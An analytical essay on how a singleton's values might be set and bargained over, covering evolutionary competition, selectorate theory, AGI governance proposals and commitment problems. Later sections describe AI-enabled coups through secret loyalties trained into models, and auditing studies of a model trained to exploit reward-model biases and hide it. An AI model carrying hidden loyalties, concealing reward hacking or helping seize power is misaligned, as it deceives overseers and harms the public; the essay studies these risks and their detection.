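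Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) looks at competition between minds that run on computers. Such minds could copy and modify themselves, so selection could act on them far faster than on animals. Those that did the most useful work with the fewest resources could make the most copies. People enjoy play, humour, art and conversation partly because these once helped their ancestors win mates and allies. If digital minds could prove their abilities more efficiently, those that gave up such pleasures to do more work might multiply faster. In the most extreme case, minds would stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete, and the economy could go on producing remarkable things that nobody was there to enjoy.

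Competition could change what the decision-makers want as well as what they do. Assadi compares this to whales, which no longer have feet. Even if somebody later brought competition under control, the people choosing the future would have values that it had already shaped.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent this by reshaping the *fitness function*, which determines which traits leave the most descendants. In the toy calculation, a tax of one new colony in three on the racers would be enough, because both groups would then double in each generation. But if racers could escape the tax by flying beyond the collector's reach, the tax would instead reward those who left.

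Patient gardeners could escape this pressure by behaving exactly like racers for now and planting their gardens when no rival can take the land. Assadi mentions this possibility, and other writers have developed it. But the gardeners have to make sure their descendants still want gardens, whereas a group that doesn't care what its descendants want can skip the checks. If checking slows the gardeners' growth by 1 per cent in each generation, they would still have about 39 per cent of the colonies after 46 generations. After 500, the racers would outnumber them by about 150 to one.

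So competition need not eliminate a value if preserving it takes very little effort or resources. Assadi notes that artificial general intelligence might make preservation easy, because machines could store complicated values with digital error correction and restore an earlier version if their goals drifted. Digital minds could therefore make values either less stable than they are now or far more stable.

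Present experience doesn't settle the matter either. Assadi observes that many societies keep practices that seem to disadvantage them. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But societies can sustain such choices partly because people live far above subsistence, and income per person can't grow forever if resources are limited. Technology also changes so fast now that competition has little time to eliminate practices that are inefficient at any one stage. If progress eventually stopped, competition could start eliminating them again.

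### Three ways to prevent it

Assadi argues that any one of three conditions could make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that help people compete but nobody wants. Independent powers could agree to give up those practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors.

The largest political units have grown over time, a trend that points toward world government, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi warns against considering only existing institutions. Someone who asked in the year 600 whether the Persians or the Byzantines would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have missed the rise of Islam. A world government would also have to last. Even one that broke up after a million years would have governed for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

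His example of coordination without a government comes from the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, the fishers there agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered locations. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one place each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best spots, and they policed the system themselves. But colonists light years apart could not see who was cheating, as fishers working side by side can. The international campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer parallel because it involved sovereign states. But giving up a refrigerant is much easier than giving up a military advantage, and Assadi treats commitment as a serious obstacle in its own right.

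In September 2025, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez interviewed a guest who hoped for international agreements on AI, with checks built into the hardware, and a democratic process for deciding what values superintelligent machines should have. He put the chance of such a future at roughly 25 to 30 per cent. In the world he described, a handful of machines would control nearly everything. If they all served the same agreed values, the result would be hard to distinguish from a shared singleton.

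Assadi uses the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as an example of how distance can defend a society. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but before farmers had ships that could reach such remote islands, the people there could go on living as they wished. Distance might protect societies in space in a similar way, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but they would have to hold out for tens of billions of years before that happens.

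Miller and Yudkowsky discussed seL4, the core of an operating system whose security rests on mathematical proof, and Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting its physical design. A proof about software holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, so an attacker can sometimes bypass the software's protections by attacking the hardware. Anyone who relies on a lasting defensive advantage has to rule out such attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

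If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, then its probability can't be lower than the probability that they all are. Assadi writes this as

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no figures. For illustration, if each of the three probabilities is 0.5, the lower bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. He adds that the bound should be lowered if people might die out or lose control to machines first. With a one in five chance of that, it would fall to 0.1.

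The word "given" matters because a world too divided to form a government may also be too divided to keep treaties. If the probability of no strong coordination were 0.8 in such a world, the bound would rise from 0.125 to 0.2. To bring the bound below 1 per cent with equal figures at each stage, someone would have to be more than 78 per cent confident in each of the three conditions, even after assuming that the earlier ones had failed. Near-certainty about a single condition would also be enough. Assadi aims to show that people who dismiss the danger need confident beliefs of this sort.

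The bound assumes that an evolutionary future can be avoided only if at least one of the three conditions holds. Patient competitors who preserved their values without giving up much might avoid that future without any of these conditions, so its true probability could be lower than the bound. It could also be much higher, because a world government might have the power to restrain competition but not use it.

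Assadi is cautious about trying to prevent an evolutionary future. If impersonal forces shape history more than decisions do, efforts to change its course may achieve little. They could also make other things worse, and he cites Caplan's global tyranny as the obvious example. If campaigners reduced the probability of no world government from 0.5 to 0.4, the bound in the illustration would fall from 0.125 to 0.1. But if one world government in four became a permanent tyranny, the probability of tyranny would rise by 0.025, cancelling the whole gain. He thinks promoting coordination among several powers may be more promising than promoting world government.

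### How many present values would survive

| Arrangement | Present values likely to survive | What could remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Single tyrant | The tyrant's own, and any that he tolerates | A change of mind or a successor |
| Shared singleton | Those of every party whose terms still hold | A coup, with no outside power to reverse it |
| Coordinated powers | Those of each power, and any they agree to protect everywhere | A power that breaks the agreement and restarts the race |
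| Uncoordinated powers | Nearly all at first, and later only those that are useful or cheap to keep | Competition |

Competition among uncoordinated powers might leave the least variety, even though they would start with the most. A tyrant who loved music and his grandchildren would preserve more of what people now care about than competing powers that had given up everything except expansion. Tyranny could still be worse, since the tyrant might also be cruel, while a world of such powers might contain nobody capable of suffering. Competition could also produce many new ways of life that no one alive today would want, leaving plenty of variety but hardly any of the values that people now hope to protect.

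A shared singleton is hard to distinguish from a set of coordinated powers. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when it was a loose confederation. Bostrom's definition depends on whether any member could leave or defy the rest. A member that could would keep some leverage after the agreement was signed, and others could flee to it or learn from it. But it could also start racing again. A group that wants its values to last therefore has to decide whether its partners or renewed competition would threaten them more.

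Another argument from the 2008 debate is that people who can't decide between a singleton and several powers should favour the singleton. A singleton can dissolve itself into independent powers if it turns out to be a mistake, while nobody can call back colonists once they have set out. But this assumes that whoever runs the singleton would be willing to give it up.

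## Who has leverage when the terms are set

People who want a say in a singleton's values can demand one only while the project still needs them. The argument for concessions depends on the project needing many people, each of whom could refuse. Political scientists have studied the similar question of how many people the ruler of an ordinary government has to satisfy and what he gives them.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

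Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues presented *selectorate theory* in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001) and expanded it two years later into a book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The theory describes a political system by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, the selectorate included almost every voter, so the leadership could easily replace any disloyal supporter.

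A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and jobs, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everybody. Suppose he has $100 million to spend and clean water would be worth $200 to each person in the country. If he needs a thousand supporters, he can pay them $100,000 each, and they will prefer the money to the water. If he needs a million, he can pay them only $100 each, and they will prefer the water. So a completely selfish ruler will serve the public if he depends on enough people.

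The size of the selectorate, the pool from which a ruler picks supporters, affects how loyal those supporters are. A supporter who helps overthrow the ruler may find that the next one doesn't need her. If each ruler picks a thousand supporters from a million candidates, the chance that the next one will pick her is about one in a thousand. If there are only two thousand candidates, her chance is one in two, and the present ruler has to treat her better. Rulers therefore do best with a small coalition and a large pool of replacements.

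Supporters want to be harder to replace, but they don't necessarily want democracy. According to the theory, a small coalition drawn from a small selectorate, as in a military junta, can also suit them. Only the people left out have a clear reason to want a large coalition. If the same is true of a singleton, its indispensable creators would demand a share for themselves but might have no interest in including anyone else.

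Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that real income per person grew by an average of 3.04 per cent a year under the 176 most democratic leaders since 1952, and by 1.78 per cent under 179 of the most autocratic. They also found that bad policy could help a ruler stay in power. Leaders with small coalitions and large black markets had a 10 per cent chance of lasting 19 years, while those who delivered peace and high growth had the same chance of lasting 13.5 years. Leaders with large coalitions had a 10 per cent chance of lasting 8 years with bad policy and 12.5 years with good policy.

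Their most vivid case is Leopold II. As king of Belgium, he depended on an elected government, and he supported public works and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo Free State, which he owned personally, he depended on a small private army. He enriched himself with slave labour there, and his regime may have killed up to ten million people. The contrast fits the theory well, though Leopold may also have cared less about Africans than about Belgians.

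The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Most countries with large winning coalitions are democracies, so a fair test has to separate the effects of coalition size and democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the method in the 2003 book attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size. When they corrected this, 28 of the 70 results they checked were no longer statistically significant, and another 5 reversed. The book's estimate that people under the largest coalitions lived almost 13.5 years longer than people under the smallest was more than four times too high. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism but ran new tests and maintained that coalition size predicts what governments provide.

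This matters because a singleton's founders might depend on many people without having elections, independent courts or a free press. If those institutions are what make democracies serve the public, needing many engineers would do little to make the founders do so. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on autocracies, also questions whether the theory's two groups are useful concepts where no effective formal institutions govern the transfer of power. Nobody has established such institutions for founding a singleton. A small coalition can also care about outsiders. For decades, South Korea's government provided schools and rapid growth while excluding most people from power.

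More supporters may even leave a ruler freer. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that a dictator who shares power with many rival groups is safer than one who shares it with a few, because the rivals can't agree on when to act against him or what should follow. The weaker groups expect the stronger ones to betray them afterwards, while the stronger groups expect the dictator to buy off the weaker ones. Miguel de la Madrid, a former president of Mexico, recalled that his power grew when the regime let in new political forces, because the old guard realised he could do without their support.

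Broad support seems to make a regime last. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reviews a study of regimes from 1789 to 2020. An otherwise average regime had about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the following year if one social group supported it, and a chance below 4 per cent if ten or more did. Larger coalitions seemed to reduce the risk of popular uprisings but not of coups. None of this measures what the supporters got in return. If Kaire is right, some of these regimes may have lasted because their supporters were too divided to demand much.

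### When machines can do the work

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country without the supporters it would need today. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow his orders and officials to run the state, and those people can refuse. The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, for example, failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader could replace the people most likely to refuse.

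He would still need the machines to obey him, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might openly order the armed forces to use systems that are loyal to him personally. Somebody inside an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to successors they helped build, and it might reach an army that didn't know about it. Or a few people might have exclusive use of systems that were far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

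In the earlier example, a ruler who needed only ten supporters could pay each of them $10 million, and would have even less reason to provide clean water. He might also depend less on everyone else for money. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a ruler facing a revolutionary threat can either suppress the freedoms that help people organise or try to satisfy them with more public goods, and that his choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. A government that taxes workers has a reason to keep them healthy and willing to work, but it would have less reason to if its revenue came from machines.

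People in many countries could help prevent such a takeover because they still make the chips and maintain the power stations that AI systems need. They would keep this leverage until robots could replace them. But a chip embargo might take years to hurt a group that already had plenty of chips, while a coup might take days. Another obstacle is that armies tend to adopt new equipment slowly and in view of other people, some of whom would have capable AI of their own. This would offer more protection if AI improved gradually than if one group suddenly pulled far ahead.

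The AIs might also refuse. In the January 2026 version of its "constitution", which describes the values it wants its AI model Claude to have, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The company's reasoning is close to that of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and if AI replaces those people, its refusal could replace theirs. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the training working and on nobody secretly removing the refusal, and the people who control the training are among those it is meant to restrain.

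A plotter's machines might also have goals that nobody chose, as any singleton's might. This risk should deter a cautious plotter, but it won't deter one who is sure his machines are loyal.

AI has already taken over much of one kind of skilled work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much the company depends on its staff. People may still decide what to build and notice when something has gone wrong. An engineer who writes no code could be the hardest to replace if only she can tell that a new model is unsafe. But a strike by programmers would probably do less damage than it would have a few years ago, because those who stayed could use Claude to do much of the strikers' work.

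### Rival developers and their staff

Leverage is still dispersed in some ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its index of AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. This is good evidence that no developer had a lasting lead in the models Epoch could measure, but it is little evidence about models that companies were keeping to themselves. It also doesn't show that leads will stay short, or that seven weeks would be too short to matter in a fast takeoff.

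When companies compete closely, most of the resulting leverage goes to the people who run them. Their staff get some, because they can threaten to join a competitor, but the general public gets very little. If the leading companies are in one country, its government might be able to take control of them all, and their rivalry would then no longer disperse power.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff of AI firms signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing in public helps people discover how many colleagues agree with them, which Kaire thinks is hard for divided elites. But people can sign without withholding any work, and we can't tell from the number of signatures whether the signers would act together if their employers ignored them, or how easily the companies could replace them.

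OpenAI's staff made a much stronger threat in November 2023, after the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days. The employees had somewhere to go, and the company could not have replaced nearly all of them at once. Their success shows that AI researchers can force a change of leadership, though here they used their leverage to reinstate the previous chief executive.

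Staff may also be able to make their employer give up a project without preventing other companies from doing it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract expire, and the Pentagon went to other companies. If several developers could build a singleton, staff at one of them could stop their employer from building it but might have no influence over the terms on which another developer does.

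### Who chooses the values now

Developers currently decide what values their systems should have. Under Anthropic's constitution, businesses that build products with Claude can adjust its behaviour, and their users can adjust it further, within limits that Anthropic sets. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has a similar structure, with some rules that neither businesses nor users can override.

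Far more people contribute to these systems than have any control over them. Millions of people wrote text that the companies used for training, mostly without knowing it would be used that way. In 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people around the world how its models should behave, and changed parts of the Model Spec in response. This gave the respondents some influence, but they could not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model they disliked. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

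Governments can force companies to change course, and might take them over if the stakes were high enough. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) got so far ahead that it became, in effect, a world government. By default, the project's governing board would choose the AGI's constitution and decide what it meant wherever it was unclear. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its government could watch it and seize control. If one government ran the project, other countries might still threaten war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment.

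A coalition of governments would be harder to threaten than a single country, especially if it included every country that the chip industry depends on. Those countries would gain seats on the board, but the rest of the world would lose its best chance of putting pressure on the project.

### A project with nine founders

Forethought's tentative proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), shows how founders could write vetoes into the rules. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry.

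Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that had agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Ordinary decisions would require a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including what values to give the machine, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block it.

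The draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits the founders' separate vote. With only the two-thirds threshold, the United States could overrule all eight partners if enough other countries supported it. It might not even need that support, because companies could buy shares but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to choose the machine's values alone.

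A veto for every founder would protect the smaller countries better but could paralyse the project. Suppose the United States makes a proposal, and each of the other eight founders independently has a one in ten chance of rejecting it. All eight would accept it only 43 per cent of the time, but at least five would accept it 99.5 per cent of the time. Anyone who wants the project to get things done will therefore hesitate to grant individual vetoes, especially as the number of partners grows.

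Forethought's proposal would also give the founders physical means of stopping the project. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it without the consent of six of the nine. If one country could operate a kill switch alone, the switch would give it more leverage than its votes would.

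The United States might not agree to any of this. Forethought suggests that other countries could offer to share the costs and guarantee a supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment, sell it to China, ban their citizens from working on American projects or start their own programme. They would have more bargaining power if they formed a coalition before approaching the United States. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments came to believe that whoever built AGI first could leave everyone else powerless.

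Being hard to replace doesn't guarantee a country a place in the founding group either. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought's proposal leaves it out so that China can join more easily. Taiwan could still buy a share later. This is only one proposal, but it shows how a more powerful country's concerns can outweigh an essential contribution.

Forethought prefers fixed votes, because if votes followed population, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It also wants the arrangement to be temporary, so that members can use what they learn when they negotiate a permanent one. They would have to agree on that within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the Netherlands and Japan might have much less leverage in that second negotiation if machines could by then design and build what those countries used to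 supply.

### What would settle the question

A contributor has a veto only if the project can't go ahead on acceptable terms without her consent. The people who wrote the training text don't have one, and a single engineer rarely does, though most of a company's researchers acting together might. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, so it comes close to having a veto over new chips, but not over the chips that developers already own. Many people would probably contribute to a singleton, but it is much less likely that each of them could hold up the project by refusing.

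We would learn more about how much leverage staff have if a leading developer lost a large share of its researchers. If it fell behind its rivals for a year, researchers would still have considerable leverage. If AI systems filled the gap within weeks, even a letter with ten times as many signatures would give them very little. Independent inspectors with access to unreleased models could check whether the gaps between companies are as small in private as they appear in public, and whether those gaps grow as AI does more of the research.

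It would also help to know who can change a model's values. Developers could publish how many people have to approve a change to the constitution or the training, and whether any of them works outside the company and can refuse. Inspectors could then test whether a small team could get around those rules and train a secret loyalty into the model without anyone noticing. If it could, the number of required approvers would not matter.

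Governments already restrict the sale of chips and chip-making equipment for reasons of security and trade. The strongest evidence that supplier countries can force concessions would be a government demanding a say over a model's values in return for its exports, and getting it. If supplier countries asked and the developers waited, bought elsewhere or built their own equipment instead, a singleton could be controlled by one country even though it depended on dozens.

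## Whether the promises would be kept

Suppose the supplier countries ask for a say over the machine's values, and the developers promise them one. Once the singleton existed, no court, rival power or other outside party could enforce that promise, because a singleton can by definition defeat any threat to itself.

### Why both sides may lose a deal they prefer

Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. Both sides prefer the deal to a fight, but at least one will have a reason to break it, and nobody can prevent that. In his example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's word. Traders who deal with each other every week often stay honest because a cheat loses next week's business, but the gunslingers lack this protection because the one who is shot dead can't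 retaliate.

The same problem arises when one state is growing stronger than another. The declining state may attack even if it expects no invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or misreads the other. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant.

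The earlier worked example, in which A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight that would destroy a tenth of everything, shows how this could spoil a bargain over a singleton. Here both parties have linear values, and the future has two periods. In the first, while the parties are still building the singleton, they have 1 unit of resources to share. In the second, when A controls the finished singleton, there are 9 units. A promises B 0.4 of the resources in each period.

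If A keeps its word, A gets 6 units and B gets 4. If they fight at the start, A can expect 5.4 and B 3.6, so both prefer the deal. But in the second period B has nothing left to withhold and no means of fighting, so A can keep all 9 units. B should therefore count only on what it receives in the first period, which is at most the 1 unit available then. Since B can expect 3.6 from fighting, it fights, and A can expect 0.6 units less than under the deal because it had no way to commit itself to keeping its promise.

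A could solve this by giving B its share in advance, if enough of the value came early. If each period were worth 1 unit, B could expect 0.72 from a fight, and A could give it 0.8 immediately. With these odds, this stops working once the second period is worth more than about 1.8 times the first. A singleton might last billions of years, in which case nearly all the value would come in the second period and A could not give B enough in advance.

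Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. He considered parties who share out benefits over time, cannot bind themselves to future shares, and can each use force to secure a share at some cost. If the balance of power shifts far enough and fast enough, they fight even when nobody is mistaken about anything. Leaving out his discount for delay, a fight follows whenever

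increase in what the rising party can secure alone > what both would save by not fighting

In the example, A can secure 5.4 units at the start and 9 later, an increase of 3.6, while peace saves only 1.

Drawing lots for the whole universe, which earlier seemed to suit parties with linear values, also depends on promises that might not be kept. Powell argues that parties in a dispute over something indivisible still have agreements they would all prefer to war, but cannot commit to honouring them. If B lost the draw before the singleton existed, it could either accept getting nothing or fight for an expected 3.6 units, so A would have to worry about B's promise as much as B worries about A's.

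### Giving away power instead of money

An elite facing a revolt has the same difficulty as A. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this difficulty to explain why the rulers of several European countries gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century rather than money. In the paper's model, the poor can threaten revolution only at certain times. If the elite offers to redistribute income but keeps its power, the payments stop when the threat passes, and the poor know this in advance. Once the poor can vote, they set the taxes themselves and no longer depend on the elite's promise. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927.

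In the model, the elite may be able to keep its power if the poor are well organised and can threaten revolution often, because the prospect of another threat makes its promises of payment credible. If threats are rare, it has to give up power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. Unlike the German socialists, contributors to a singleton may have leverage only once. If the model is right, they should ask for a lasting say in decisions and be wary of promises of payment.

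The evidence for the model is mixed. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined all cases of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. In some, rulers chose reform deliberately, as Frederick VII of Denmark did in 1848, but most looked messier. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responds to a correction that Acemoglu and Robinson made to their main formal result, so the exact point at which the model's elite gives up power shouldn't carry much weight.

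Two of the model's assumptions matter more for a singleton. The first is that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people is hard once they have votes and parties. The second is that the poor are a majority. In this model, giving the vote to a group too small to decide elections doesn't make promises to that group more credible. A founder with a tenth of the votes in a singleton would have the same problem unless the founding rules gave it something more than votes.

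### Small states in the American Senate

Several written constitutions have tried to give a weaker party more than a promise. Under the American confederation, each state had one vote in Congress. When delegates met in Philadelphia in 1787 to replace the confederation, the larger states wanted representation by population, but Delaware had instructed its delegates to defend the equal vote. The compromise based representation in the House of Representatives on population and gave every state two seats in the Senate.

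The small states' leverage would shrink once they had joined the union, so they wanted protection against later changes. Most amendments to the Constitution need the approval of three-quarters of the states. Article V also requires a state's consent before it can lose its equal vote in the Senate. Delaware could therefore keep its equal vote without having to trust the other states or find allies to outvote them.

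The promise has held for more than two centuries, although it now favors small states much more than it did at first. In 1790, the largest state had roughly twelve times as many people as the smallest. California now has nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming, and each still has two senators.

The one serious lapse came after the Civil War, when Congress refused to seat senators from the defeated Confederate states until they met its terms. For most of them, those terms included ratifying the Fourteenth Amendment. President Andrew Johnson protested that these states had no representation. The last of them returned in 1870. Whatever the merits of Congress's terms, a state that had just lost a war could not count on Article V.

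### Voters of colour in the Cape

When four British colonies formed the Union of South Africa, they disagreed about race and the vote. The Cape Colony let men of any race vote if they met certain qualifications, and its delegates insisted on keeping this rule, which the other colonies refused to adopt. The South Africa Act of 1909 let the Cape keep its rule but allowed only people of European descent to sit in the new parliament.

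As a safeguard, South Africa's parliament could take the vote from people in the Cape because of their race only if both houses sat together and two-thirds of all their members agreed. Changing that rule required the same procedure. Britain's parliament backed the arrangement at first, but the Statute of Westminster of 1931 freed South Africa's parliament from most British control.

In 1936, the government broke the promise while obeying the safeguard. It won the necessary two-thirds and removed the Cape's black African voters from the common roll. Voters classed as Coloured, the official term for people of mixed ancestry, kept their place for another twenty years. The National Party tried to remove them in 1951 with an ordinary majority, but the country's highest court struck the law down. Parliament then passed a law declaring itself a court with power to overrule the judges, and the judges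 struck down that law too.

In 1955, the government used an ordinary majority to enlarge the Senate from 48 members to 89 and change how they were chosen, which gave it 77 of the seats. It had also won 94 of the 159 seats in the lower house, so it could count on 171 votes in a joint sitting, where it needed 166. Parliament removed the coloured voters in 1956, and the court upheld the change after the government had added judges to it.

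### Eritrea's federation with Ethiopia

Eritrea had been an Italian colony and then came under British administration. In 1950, the United Nations decided to join it to Ethiopia as a self-governing unit under the Ethiopian crown, and the federation began in 1952. Eritrea had its own constitution, elected assembly, courts, flag and official languages, while the federal government controlled defence, foreign affairs and the currency.

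The United Nations was supposed to safeguard the federation. Its commissioner reported that only the General Assembly could amend the federal arrangement, and that the Assembly could take up any violation. But the United Nations had no troops in Eritrea, and the "federal government" was in practice the government of Emperor Haile Selassie. Under Ethiopian pressure, Eritrea lost its flag, its official languages and much of its power to govern itself. In November 1962, with Ethiopian forces in the capital, its assembly voted to dissolve the federation, and Ethiopia annexed the territory. The United Nations did nothing effective to stop this. Eritreans fought for thirty years, and their country became independent in 1993.

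### What the surviving promise had

Only the first of the three promises survived, although all three were in writing and had a safeguard. The small American states could block a change themselves. Coloured voters in the Cape depended on white members of parliament to protect them, and on a two-thirds rule that an ordinary majority could weaken by adding senators. Eritreans depended on an outside body that had no army nearby and little to lose if the promise was broken.

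The stronger parties also had different motives. Haile Selassie and the National Party each had a strong reason to break the agreement and enough unity to act on it. America's large states have rarely had a common purpose, and many smaller states would oppose any attempt to make the Senate proportional. Equal representation may have survived partly because no group with the power to end it has had a strong enough reason to do so. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

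Eritrea is the most worrying precedent for a singleton because its partner controlled all the serious means of force. Even there, other states could have intervened. But Bostrom's definition rules out only challengers able to defeat the singleton, so the singleton could consist of several creators who check one another. A party could then keep some leverage after the singleton formed, which would bring the party's position closer to Delaware's.

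### A goal that needs no enforcer

Designers could write the concession into a machine's goals, which no one could do with an emperor or a parliament. If the machine's utility function included B's values, or its instructions reserved two-fifths of all resources for them, it would serve B in the second period without any pressure. This answers the commitment problem, which arises because the stronger party will later want to break the deal. A machine whose goals matched the deal would have no reason to break it.

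A built-in goal needs no enforcer only if three demanding conditions hold. The machine must have the goal that the parties agreed on, the goal must not change, and every party must be able to verify both of these things before it gives up its leverage. If B can't verify the goal, B has no reason to stop fighting, even if A has been honest.

With linear values, a fight is worth 0.36 of everything to B, and A is offering 0.40. If B would get nothing when the arrangement failed, it should accept only if it is at least 90 per cent sure of success. If success depends on three separate conditions and B is equally sure of each, given the ones before, it must be about 96.5 per cent sure of each. A party with square-root values gets a utility of 0.63 from a certain 0.40 and 0.38 from a fight, so it needs to be only about 60 per cent sure overall.

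Some failures shouldn't count against the deal. If nobody knew how to give a machine the goals its builders intended, a machine B built after winning the fight would go wrong too. B should worry about a failure that destroys its share but would not have happened if B had built the machine alone, such as one caused by a hidden instruction to serve only A.

Keeping a goal stable could be as hard as choosing it. Tomasik points out that a compromise that divides the universe at the outset assumes machines can preserve their goals for billions of years while they keep learning and changing, which he thinks would be very difficult. Copies in different galaxies might develop different goals and eventually come into conflict.

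Assadi mentions resetting a machine whose goals have drifted as a remedy, but this is dangerous because whoever can restore an old goal can probably install a new one. If A controls the reset, B again depends on A's word. If nobody can change the machine, nobody can correct a mistake in the agreement either. People who write a constitution face the same choice, and the creators could avoid it only by sharing the power to make changes.

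A singleton with a stable goal could also follow the agreement exactly and still leave one party with almost nothing. Critch's shifting weights would do this to a party that kept making bad predictions.

### Inspecting the machine before activation

Former enemies might cooperate on what Assadi calls "treaty bots", robots built jointly to enforce an agreement. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't secretly altered the design. Assadi doubts that they could be, and cites a 2015 contest that invited programmers to write software for nuclear warhead inspections that would give false results but look sound to experts reading the code. The winning program behaved properly in tests. In a real inspection, it changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

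That program was ordinary computer code, which experts can read line by line. Modern AI systems consist largely of numbers adjusted during training, and even their makers only partly understand them. Some writers expect advanced machines to make firm promises to one another by sharing their code. Assadi replies that if such machines are like larger versions of present systems, they may understand their code little better than we understand our brains.

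Inspection also raises the secrecy problem described earlier, because B could copy whatever A showed it. Assadi mentions *zero-knowledge proofs*, a mathematical technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. These proofs might one day let A release only the information that matters for the bargain. But the parties would first have to turn "this machine will respect B's share" into a precise statement about the machine, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a complicated AI system.

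Researchers have begun to test how well inspectors can find hidden aims. In 2025, a team at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known biases in the automated systems that score such models, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

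AI agents have done less well than people at this task. When Anthropic later had agents inspect the same model, a single agent found the aim in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 per cent. In 2026, a group that included Anthropic researchers released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, so that others could compare methods of detection. The group found that some training methods made the hidden behaviour much harder to detect than others did. In a bargain between rivals, a party that meant to cheat could choose the training method that made its cheating hardest to detect.

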